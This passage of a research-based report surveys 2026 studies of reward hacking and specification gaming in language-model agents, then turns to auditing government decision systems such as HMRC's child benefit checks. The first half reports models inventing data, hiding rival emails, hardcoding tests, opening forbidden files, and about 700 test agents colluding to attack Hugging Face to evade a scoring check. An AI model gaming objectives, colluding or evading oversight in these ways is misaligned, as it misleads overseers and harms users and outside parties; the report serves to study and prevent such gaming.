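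*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a simplified boat race into a text grid for language models. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one rewarded square, even after noting in its written reasoning that it was moving back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao had not told it the objective, so it may have misunderstood the task. To test this explanation, they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its score on the intended goal rose from −9 to 22, but a related model with reasoning training reached 48 without that instruction.

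Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the rewards. The rewarded score went up, but performance on the intended goal did not improve and sometimes got worse. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before trying anything better. Neither a larger model nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved the problem.

Good scores can also mislead testers. In another grid, where the safe behaviour was to accept being switched off, a model appeared to do so because it treated the off switch as an item to collect. A tester who saw only the score would have expected the model to behave safely elsewhere.

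### Gaming after training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether finished models exploit flawed objectives in ordinary work. They built eight settings, five of them outside coding. Data entry counts as coding here because the model works through a command line.

| Setting | Task | What counts as gaming |
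|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then send each one a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for angry customers |
| Data entry | Complete several written tasks, one of which has an empty file | Inventing an answer for the empty file |
| Email assistant | Mark emails for the user to read or ignore | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Recording an invalid sale to reach the quota |
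| Programming (easy and hard versions) | Pass a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing the wrong test as well |
| Multiple choice: answers | Answer a question after learning that a wrong answer will score highest | Choosing the wrong answer |
| Multiple choice: actions | Choose between two actions | Choosing the unacceptable one because it earns more |

In customer service, for example, a model that left out the link for 40% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones would have a gaming rate of 30%. Every tested model gamed the objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often.

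To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of publicly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems, such as maths and coding, whose answers a program can check. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The 32% increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the next smallest increase was 56%.

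The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with much of the training having involved code. Some of the increase probably reflects skill, because the earlier models often got stuck in the more complicated tasks before they reached anything to exploit. Either way, a buyer should expect more gaming from a model after such training. Longer reasoning during use had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

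Explicitly forbidding the specific exploit in each setting reduced gaming for every model except one that already did little of it. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but changed much less in programming. In data entry, telling models to skip any task they could not do reduced invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. An agency that uses a model to process forms could easily add the same instruction.

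People can only forbid exploits they have thought of. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people using these models in real work would not know the full range of exploits, so their instructions would probably achieve less than those in the experiment.

### Newer models

Most of those models date from 2025. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents, models with tools that let them act on a computer. Most of its ten kinds of task contain a planted clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image file points to a document that contains the coordinates. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the document, but not if it only finds the pointer.

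Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were both close to 47%. A model's written statement of good intentions was a poor guide to its behaviour. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

These rates show what agents do when honest effort keeps failing, not how they behave in everyday use. In several tasks, honest work could not succeed. The program that checked a jigsaw-counting task rejected the true number of pieces, and the one for protein design accepted only the planted answers. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

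They also repeated the tasks with a reminder added to the instructions. The table shows the average cheating score, to the nearest per cent.

| Agent | No reminder | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |

Changing a single sentence in the instructions could alter the result just as much. In a chess test, agents were first told to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. When the researchers asked them to show their ability against other players instead, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. The software around a model also affects the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its maker's own software and 96.6% with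 a general-purpose alternative. A model's published cheating rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it will cheat in a system with different wording and tools.

### Does a better model game less?

Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less than newer agents from the same companies. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to use the ones they found. But *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps in more capable models.

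One benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but agents with weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap also grew with program length. The 90th-percentile gap, a measure of the worst cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the gap only roughly.

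The two benchmarks measure different things. A program whose parts work separately but not together may be badly built, and a more capable model builds better programs. But some of the gap was clearly gaming. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected results of the visible tests. The ability that helps a model do a job properly also helps it find a hidden file, so an agency that upgrades its model may get better work on most cases and more gaming on the cases the model can't solve.

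Task difficulty is one of the better predictors of whether a model will game its objective. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle and made the games harder in steps. For most models and games, loophole use increased with difficulty. When models could remember earlier games in a series, those that had used a loophole once nearly always used it again. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model searched for existing solutions to hard programming problems, even though the test environment no longer contained any.

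Predicting which loophole a model will use is harder. In tests by Roth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited a planted program bug in 8% of runs and read its opponent's leaked instructions in 34%. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, exploiting the bug in 28% of runs and reading the instructions in 3%. An agency that tests for one kind of gaming therefore learns little about the others.

### Predicting when gaming will take hold

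A developer who cannot close a known loophole may still be able to predict when it will start to dominate training. Deng and colleagues define this *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the loophole. They found that models that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes reached onset later, so the starting rate alone is not a reliable forecast. Onset also depends on the rest of the training setup, including the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

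Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset for a recipe that nobody has tried. It works in five steps:

1. Sort every attempt into one of three categories: correct, hacking or other.
2. Before training, have the model attempt each problem many times, and record how often each category occurs.
3. Run a few cheap training runs with a small model. Use them to estimate how the results on one problem change the chances of each category on all the others.
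4. Simulate the new recipe. Draw random attempts from the current probabilities, update the probabilities, and move on to the next problems in the recipe.
5. Repeat the whole simulation 100 times, and record the onset each time.

The simulator ignores the billions of numbers inside the model and tracks only these probabilities. For each problem it keeps a quantity *Δ*, which is how far training has shifted the logarithm of the odds of hacking compared with "other". It keeps a similar quantity for correct answers. Apart from a term that smooths the changes, the update is

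new *Δ* = *Δ* + *ρ* × (*A* × *Δ* + *b*)

*ρ* varies with the learning rate, *A* strengthens or weakens the existing shift, and *b* adds the effect of the latest attempts, including attempts at other problems. The researchers estimate the parameters behind *A* and *b* from the low-compute runs.

An example shows why gaming can seem to start suddenly. Suppose a model initially hacks in 2% of its attempts at a problem, answers correctly in 8% and does something else in 90%, and training steadily raises *Δ* for hacking while *Δ* for correct answers stays at zero.

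| *Δ* for hacking | Share of attempts that hack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 53% |

Equal pushes raise the rate by 3 percentage points at first and by 24 at the end. A developer who saw the rate rise from 2% to 5% might easily dismiss the increase, although the model would already be a quarter of the way to onset.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs, covering 33 settings and more than 19 million attempts. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten of these runs, all of a model with 0.6 billion parameters on one recipe. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters on eight recipes, and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the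 simulator ordered the recipes perfectly.

The researchers also predicted the onset from five real runs of each recipe, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. A simulation can predict it more accurately because real runs of the same recipe vary a good deal by chance, and five are too few to average out that variation.

The 11.3% average error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant and the researchers recorded the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the five real runs. The simulator has almost no advantage for early onsets, scoring 0.079 against the real runs' 0.083 on a measure of how well each method predicted the earliest fifth (lower is better). A cautious developer cares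 most about these early cases, so the simulator is more useful for comparing recipes than for choosing a safe point to stop training.

The researchers used it that way to choose among different orders for the training problems. With the four orders they picked, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. Starting with easy problems and moving on to hard ones, a common practice, made onset earlier. This may be because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit. The new orders only delayed the gaming, so a developer would still have to stop training in time.

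Simulation can also save processor time. The ten small runs took about 133 hours and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so simulation takes less time than running the larger model once there are about three recipes to test.

The forecasts apply more narrowly than these figures suggest. The project covered two loopholes, both known in advance, and the main test used only one. The method also depended on a program that could reliably label each attempt as hacking or not. All the problems came from one pool of about a thousand programming exercises, and even the larger model was small by current standards. The program would label a new exploit "correct" if it passed the official tests and "other" if it did not, and the simulator would not predict its spread.

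### Searching for flaws in the reward

Another approach is to search for the loopholes directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model, one that predicts which answers people would prefer. A second model, the detector, learns to recognise exploits from the activity inside the reward model, and the attacker loses points whenever the detector flags an answer as a likely exploit.

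The detector needs examples of exploits to learn from, so the method selects suspicious answers by the attacker. These score higher than the answer people preferred, but differ from a rejected answer in another direction than the preferred one does. The researchers then freeze the detector and use it to train an ordinary model, with

adjusted reward = reward × (detector's confidence that the answer is genuine)^*γ*

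If *γ* is 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with a confidence of 0.2 keeps 4%, so exploiting the reward model is no longer worthwhile.

In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, ordinary training raised the rate of gaming on programming tasks from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the detector, the rate rose only to 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems without gaming. The detector also nearly eliminated the increase in *sycophancy* (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy).

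The method still depends on the detector's training data. A detector trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising padded answers, but detectors trained on either of these were little better than chance at recognising gaming in code. Exploits spread to new tasks more easily than detection does. An attacker trained only to game programming tasks was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training.

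Adversarial search and simulation would work well together. A developer could search for exploits, train a detector on them, and then simulate when a model would learn them under different training recipes. But the search needs access to the reward model's internals, which an agency buying a finished product will rarely have. The experiments also measured three kinds of gaming that researchers already knew about, so they don't show that the search would find a new kind. And the search looks for flaws only in how the reward model scores answers, while an agent with a computer may be able to access the scoring software.

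### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had reduced some of their usual safeguards and intended each agent to work alone. The independent evaluator METR later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These numbers are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and did not have all the data.

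The agents attacked another company, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

Some of this fits the earlier evidence that models game more when honest work fails, since many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions did not match the goals of their tasks. But the form of the failure surprised even specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation. She had not expected so many agents to work together, or some to risk failing their own tasks to help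 the others. She had also assumed that they were trying to steal the answers.

Her surprise shows what a well-informed outsider expected, but OpenAI had more evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already communicated in unexpected ways through the same shared software in May, and had caused it to fail in early July. Someone who took those events seriously could have predicted more messages between agents, though perhaps not an attack on another company.

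SimHack would not have predicted it either, since its categories describe single answers and don't cover cooperation. CheatBench, which came out later, tests agents one at a time.

### Which parts are predictable

The safest forecast is that the system will game its objective. Even a system that games only one task in a hundred has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 tasks, if the tasks are independent. The agency should therefore assume that some of the system's good results are false, and decide in advance how to find them.

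The timing of gaming is predictable only under the conditions SimHack requires, which few buyers can meet. But an agency that uses a finished model can more easily predict where gaming will be concentrated. It can expect most of it in cases the system cannot complete legitimately, such as applications with missing documents or contradictory records. The agency can list such cases before launch, let the system refer them to a person, and make sure referrals don't lower the system's score.

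A designer can predict roughly how a system will exploit its objective by tracing everything the score depends on and asking what the system could do to each part.

| What the score depends on | Exploit to expect | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Looking the answer up or copying someone else's work | Phan and colleagues |
| The checking program | Supplying a fake test, or memorising the visible ones | Deng and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
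| The people who give ratings | Asking only satisfied customers for a rating | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues |
| The record of the work | Inventing entries for work that was never done | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues |

Someone drawing up this table before July 2026 would probably have expected attempts to interfere with the scoring program, but might not have included a row for other agents. A list of forbidden exploits doesn't protect against exploits it omits, so restricting what the system can reach is safer. A benefits office could let an agent open only the case it is working on, and keep the scoring software on a separate machine. OpenAI wrongly thought its agents were isolated, so the office should test those barriers as carefully as it tests the model.

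## Auditing a system in service

A decision system in daily use produces evidence that was unavailable before launch. Staff have acted on its output, people have complained or appealed, and some outcomes are known. An *audit* is a structured check of that evidence against a stated standard, by the system's owner or by outsiders. The choice of standard matters because an auditor who checks only whether a system predicts its target can give it a good report even if the target is wrong.

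### What an auditor needs

To detect a gap between the proxy and the goal, an auditor needs to know how the target is defined, including who records it and what counts as a success. A hit rate of 60% means little until the auditor knows whether a "hit" is a proven fraud, a small mistake or an unanswered letter. The auditor also needs a measure of the goal from a separate source, such as the hospital records used to check the child-protection tool in Allegheny County.

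Outcomes for people the system did not select are harder to get. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 claims, and staff find that 400 of them are wrong. An auditor then has staff examine 1,000 unflagged claims chosen at random, and 20 are wrong. That rate of 2% implies about 1,980 wrong claims among the 99,000 that the model did not flag. The auditor needs both sets of results to see that the model is much better than chance at finding wrong claims but has found only about a sixth of them.

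Finally, the auditor needs the record of overrides and appeals. The totals are easy to misread. If staff rarely override a system, they may agree with it, have no time to argue, or be forbidden to override it. Many people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal. The individual cases are more useful, since an auditor can sample the disagreements and find out who was right.

### Who can see what

| Auditor | Usually sees | Usually misses | Example |
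|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own staff | The target, the scores and the reasons for past changes | Harm that the agency doesn't record, and questions that managers don't ask | Fairness checks on a UK benefits model |
| A firm hired for the purpose | The data that its client supplies | Anything outside the contract | Audits of hiring tools in New York City |
| A public watchdog with legal powers | Internal papers, staff and unpublished figures | Data that the agency never collected | The UK's review of child benefit checks |
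| Researchers, journalists and campaigners | Public documents and the experience of the people affected | Often the target, the scores and the cases not selected | A study of Twitter's ranking |

Internal auditors have the best access, but they may have to judge their own employer. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people who have just claimed the country's main working-age benefit. In a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department weighed its statistical results alongside the scale of the fraud, its safeguards and the delay to people's payments. One such analysis found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*,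 the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Outsiders could question that judgement only because a legal charity, the Public Law Project, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

The same model shows why an auditor should ask for more than one measure. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomly chosen control group. But DWP told Members of Parliament (MPs) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Both statements can be true, as in the example of the 1,000 flagged claims. DWP can't say how much fraud in advances remains. Its estimate for 2024–25 was between nothing and £60 million, and Beyond the Vote (2026) notes that it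 has no formal programme of random enquiries to narrow that range.

Outsiders often struggle to find out that a system exists. The UK government's public register of its algorithms held 125 records in March 2026, only 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The department in charge of the register admitted it was incomplete.

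### Child benefit and travel records

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants must live in the UK, but nobody has to reconfirm a claim until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family has emigrated. HMRC wanted to stop those payments without affecting other claimants. As a proxy for emigration, it used Home Office travel data to look for claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

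The travel data had known faults. They recorded an intention to travel, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the UK. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry could appear never to have returned. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC allowed for these faults in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that claimants still had a job in the UK, and dropped those cases. For everyone else, they stopped payments immediately and asked for proof of residence.

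The scheme changed in three ways before HMRC expanded it in August 2025. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because experienced staff were unavailable and managers thought it was too complicated for temporary workers. It sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to most European countries. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the launch.

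| | Pilot, 2024 | Expanded scheme, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Dropped after the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 527 people with UK jobs in the pilot never lost a payment, but the 5,327 in the expanded scheme lost theirs and got them back later.

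Press reports put the number of families wrongly cut off at about 17,000 (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). HMRC later found that its early counts had mistakenly included cases it screened but never opened (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). The best official figures are in a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. Roughly three in five of the suspended families were therefore entitled to the money.

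Both totals are imperfect measures of who had left the country. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so a few of the 14,400 may have emigrated. The ineligible total of 9,300 is more doubtful, because HMRC ends the claims of people who don't reply. In January 2026 about 5,600 open cases had no response, and PublicTechnology reports that HMRC deemed those claimants to have left. Many probably had. But if most of the 5,600 ended up in the ineligible total, over half of that total would be people who hadn't replied. The IRS's no-change rate has a similar fault. An auditor could check a sample of the cases with no reply against school registers or later tax records.

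The share of closed cases that were ineligible also rose as more cases closed, from 8% in December 2025 to 41% by February. People entitled to the money replied quickly, while HMRC had to wait before closing the cases of those who didn't. Anyone auditing a system partway through should therefore report the open cases too, and avoid treating the closed ones as typical.

HMRC learned of the problem from telephone calls, MPs and the press. Its indicators covered ineligible claims and losses prevented, and it had no target for how claimants fared. In the week of 29 September, calls reached 13% of active enquiries, up from 4% two weeks earlier. HMRC opened about 14,600 of its roughly 24,200 enquiries after that week and before pausing at the end of October. The ratio of calls to active enquiries had also reached 10% in August, when there were few cases, so a simple alarm might have gone off too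 early. An auditor who relied on complaints would have seen nothing unusual, because complaints about child benefit checks as a whole did not rise.

HMRC could have foreseen much of this from the pilot. The payroll check had removed 13% of cases, which implies that about 3,000 families in the expanded scheme would lose payments if HMRC skipped it. The true number was higher, perhaps because the search period was longer and the check that HMRC later restored was more lenient. Comparing the system HMRC had tested with the one it was about to launch would have revealed all three changes, but nobody did so, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. In mid-November, HMRC still told the Cabinet Office that it expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

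The case also shows why an auditor should ask for records of decisions. In a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the government described the payroll check as "inadvertently omitted", but the National Audit Office found that staff had chosen to move it at a workshop in May 2025. Better procedures are the remedy for an accident, but when staff choose a change without asking who it would harm, someone needs the authority to refuse it.

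HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored, and it now gives people at least a month to reply before stopping any money. Almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, but about 3,400 were still open. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million first forecast. HMRC wants to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel, and promises safeguards this time. An auditor should still look closely at this change, because HMRC is making it to recover lost savings and searching a longer period by accident caused trouble in 2025.

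### Benefit reviews that count every mistake

DWP's Targeted Case Reviews re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. When they began, a risk-based system assessed all claims more than six months old and selected those it rated most at risk (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, *Targeted Case Reviews*, 2023). Ministers list the reviews among their measures against fraud, but DWP publishes results for *incorrectness*, which covers any mistake on a claim. The count in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) includes people whom the department had been underpaying.

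By March 2025, staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found something incorrect in 243,600 claims, or 21%. The share of incorrect claims fell from 32% in the first year to 24% and then 20%. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that the last figure was lower than the department expected. Staff may have worked through the most suspicious claims and moved on to more ordinary ones, or claims in general may have become more accurate, since the estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in the same year. Reviewing a random group of claims alongside the targeted ones would help to distinguish between these explanations.

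The savings figure needs checking too. The department put total savings at £1,168 million, of which only £581 million fell within the three years. The rest comes from assumptions about how long an overpayment would have continued if nobody had found it. An auditor could test those assumptions on overpayments that ended without a review.

DWP is testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make all the decisions and that some of the model's criteria will stay secret. The department says the model is for finding claims that may need a review, but that doesn't reveal what it is trained to predict. If DWP uses the obvious label, the results of past reviews, the model will learn to find mistakes of every kind.

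Suppose one claim has a 60% chance of containing a £15 monthly mistake, and another has a 20% chance of containing a £600 monthly fraud. A model trained to predict whether a claim is incorrect ranks the first higher, even though the expected loss is £9 a month on the first and £120 on the second. A model trained to predict the amount overpaid would reverse the order, but it would not flag underpaid claimants.

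Past reviews also have selective labels, because they cover only claims that an earlier system or member of staff found suspicious. DWP already has a better source in the representative sample of claims behind its national estimates. Its *Background information and methodology note* describes these estimates, which separate fraud, claimants' errors and the department's own errors. An auditor could run the new model on that sample to see which of the three it finds and whom it misses.

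This gap is visible in published statistics, and was foreseeable once the department decided to count fraud and honest mistakes together. Nobody has shown that the new model does harm, but there is some evidence about the reviews themselves. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. The sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are.

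Parliament has found it hard to get the figures an audit would need. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals staff upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A review isn't formally a fraud investigation, so the answer is consistent with the trial that DWP later confirmed. An outside auditor should ask about every decision that a model influences, whatever the agency calls it.

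### A care assessment that assessors could not correct

In Australia, the Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much government-funded home care an older person receives. An assessor enters information about the person, and an algorithm uses it to recommend a funding package. The proxy is the resulting classification, and the goal is to give the person enough help to live at home.

The federal ombudsman, Ian Anderson, criticised the tool in a 104-page report in October 2026. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises coverage in *The Guardian*, reports that he called it unreasonable and unfair. Assessors could not change a result themselves, even when they thought it clinically wrong. The government had not published any meaningful explanation of how the algorithm reached its results.

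The ban on overrides harms people directly and also deprives auditors of evidence. When staff can overrule a system, each override records a case the system may have got wrong, and a cluster of them may point to a group whose needs the algorithm misses. Here the assessors' disagreements left no such record. Since July they have been able to refer mistaken results to the health department, so an auditor could start with those referrals. Anderson doubted that this was enough and wanted the law to let assessors correct results themselves.

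He also found that the government had described trials and consultations on earlier versions of the tool as if they applied to the current one. HMRC's pilot had the same weakness, since it tested a process that families in the expanded scheme never went through. The tool's inputs were uncertain too, because the responsible agency had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have.

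To measure the gap directly, an auditor could have experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, then compare the clinicians' assessments with those results. The auditor would also follow the sample to see who fell, went into hospital or moved to a nursing home. The most important part of the sample would be the people the tool placed in a low funding band, because it may have underestimated their needs.

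The lack of explanation, at least, was foreseeable. A royal commission had already recommended more transparency in automated government decisions after investigating Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income figures to demand repayment of welfare debts people often didn't owe. The ombudsman found that the agency behind the care tool had not carried out the transparency recommendations.

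### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

Researchers outside a company can sometimes obtain both an independent measure and the unselected cases without the company's help, as Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) did in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts largely by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user would like, share or reply to them. Milli and colleagues examined whether this gave people the posts they would say they wanted.

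In February 2023, researchers recruited about 800 users and collected both the posts that the algorithm put at the top of each user's feed and the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The second set shows roughly what the user would have seen without the algorithm. Participants then answered questions about both sets in random order. The experiment did not change anyone's feed, so it measured reactions to posts and not the effects of months of use.

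Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of other political posts, and 46% contained hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, and said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the angry and hostile content, but it might also have shown people less from the other side.

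A designer could have predicted that engagement would be a poor proxy for satisfaction, because furious and delighted replies both count as engagement. Stated preferences are also imperfect, since people may claim more serious tastes than they have, or reject a post they would have been better off reading. A company that sells advertising may also care more about attention than satisfaction, in which case the ranking may have served its owner well. The study measured a gap between engagement and users' stated preferences, but only the company knows how far it aimed to satisfy those preferences.

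### Error profiles

The pattern of a system's mistakes can help an auditor work out whose interests it serves. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat algorithm-using institutions as agents of the public, with interests of their own. They call the pattern an *error profile*. It includes the balance between false positives, such as stopping an eligible family's payments, and false negatives, such as paying someone who has left the country, as well as differences in accuracy between groups. If one kind of mistake costs the institution money and the other mostly harms other people, the institution has a reason to tolerate more of the second kind.

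HMRC's finances show how this can happen. It estimated that the scheme would save £14 for every £1 it spent, based on a pilot in which 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claim. The government usually expects at least £3. If every enquiry costs the same and every ineligible claim found saves the same amount, the scheme would still return £3 with only 13% of enquiries finding an ineligible claim (61 × 3 ÷ 14). HMRC would then be investigating between six and seven eligible families for each ineligible one. This calculation is rough because the £14 includes savings from some smaller schemes, but it shows that the financial test puts almost no limit on false positives.

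A family with two children loses about £180 if HMRC suspends its payments for four weeks. HMRC later repays the money, so the loss doesn't show up in a measure based on public spending. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cited this low figure as a sign that claimants had fared reasonably well, but the figure may also mean that few people knew they could ask for compensation.

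An auditor should ask for wrongful suspensions as a share of all the cases checked and as a share of all suspensions, because the choice of denominator can make the same mistakes look trivial or serious. In the pilot, HMRC suspended 1,411 eligible families. They made up 0.7% of the 200,000 families whose records it had sent to the Home Office, but 39% of the 3,656 families it suspended. HMRC used the first kind of figure in its equality assessment, when it predicted that the scheme would affect under 1% of recipients and impose only a small administrative burden on those who were eligible.

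Differences between groups can point to a cause. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. Elsewhere the figure was about 60%. Many people in Northern Ireland return from abroad through Dublin and drive home across a border where no travel records are collected. This pattern looks more like neglect than self-interest, because HMRC gained nothing from suspending payments to people who were entitled to them.

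A lopsided profile can also be right, as in emergency triage. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume that an institution must disclose more when there are asymmetries or group differences, unless it can explain them well. They also argue that it can publish error rates while showing its code only to a regulator. DWP, for example, could report how often its new model flags correct claims from disabled people or foreign nationals.

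An agency can't measure every kind of error by looking only at the cases it selected. HMRC knows roughly how many eligible families it suspended, but it can't tell from the travel data how many emigrants the data missed. HMRC already estimates fraud and error across all child benefit claims. If it ran the travel check on the claims it examines for that estimate, it could count both kinds of mistake.

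### Hiring tools in New York City

An audit can compare groups carefully without testing whether a system achieves its goal. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The main result is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 27 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

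The law does not require the auditor to check whether people with high scores do the job well, which is what an employer wants. A lottery would therefore do extremely well in this audit. It would select about the same share of every group, so its impact ratios would all be close to 1, but it would be useless for finding good workers. A tool that scored people on the length of their CVs might also pass. Selection rates still matter, because a tool that rejects most women is worth investigating however well it predicts job performance.

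Answering that question would require a measure of good work that is independent of the score. Managers' ratings are the obvious measure, but managers may be biased or may have seen the score, and employers have ratings only for people they hired. An employer could have its current staff complete the assessment and compare their scores with their sales or error rates. It could also hire a few randomly chosen candidates who scored just below the cut-off, and have managers who don't know the scores judge their work a year later.

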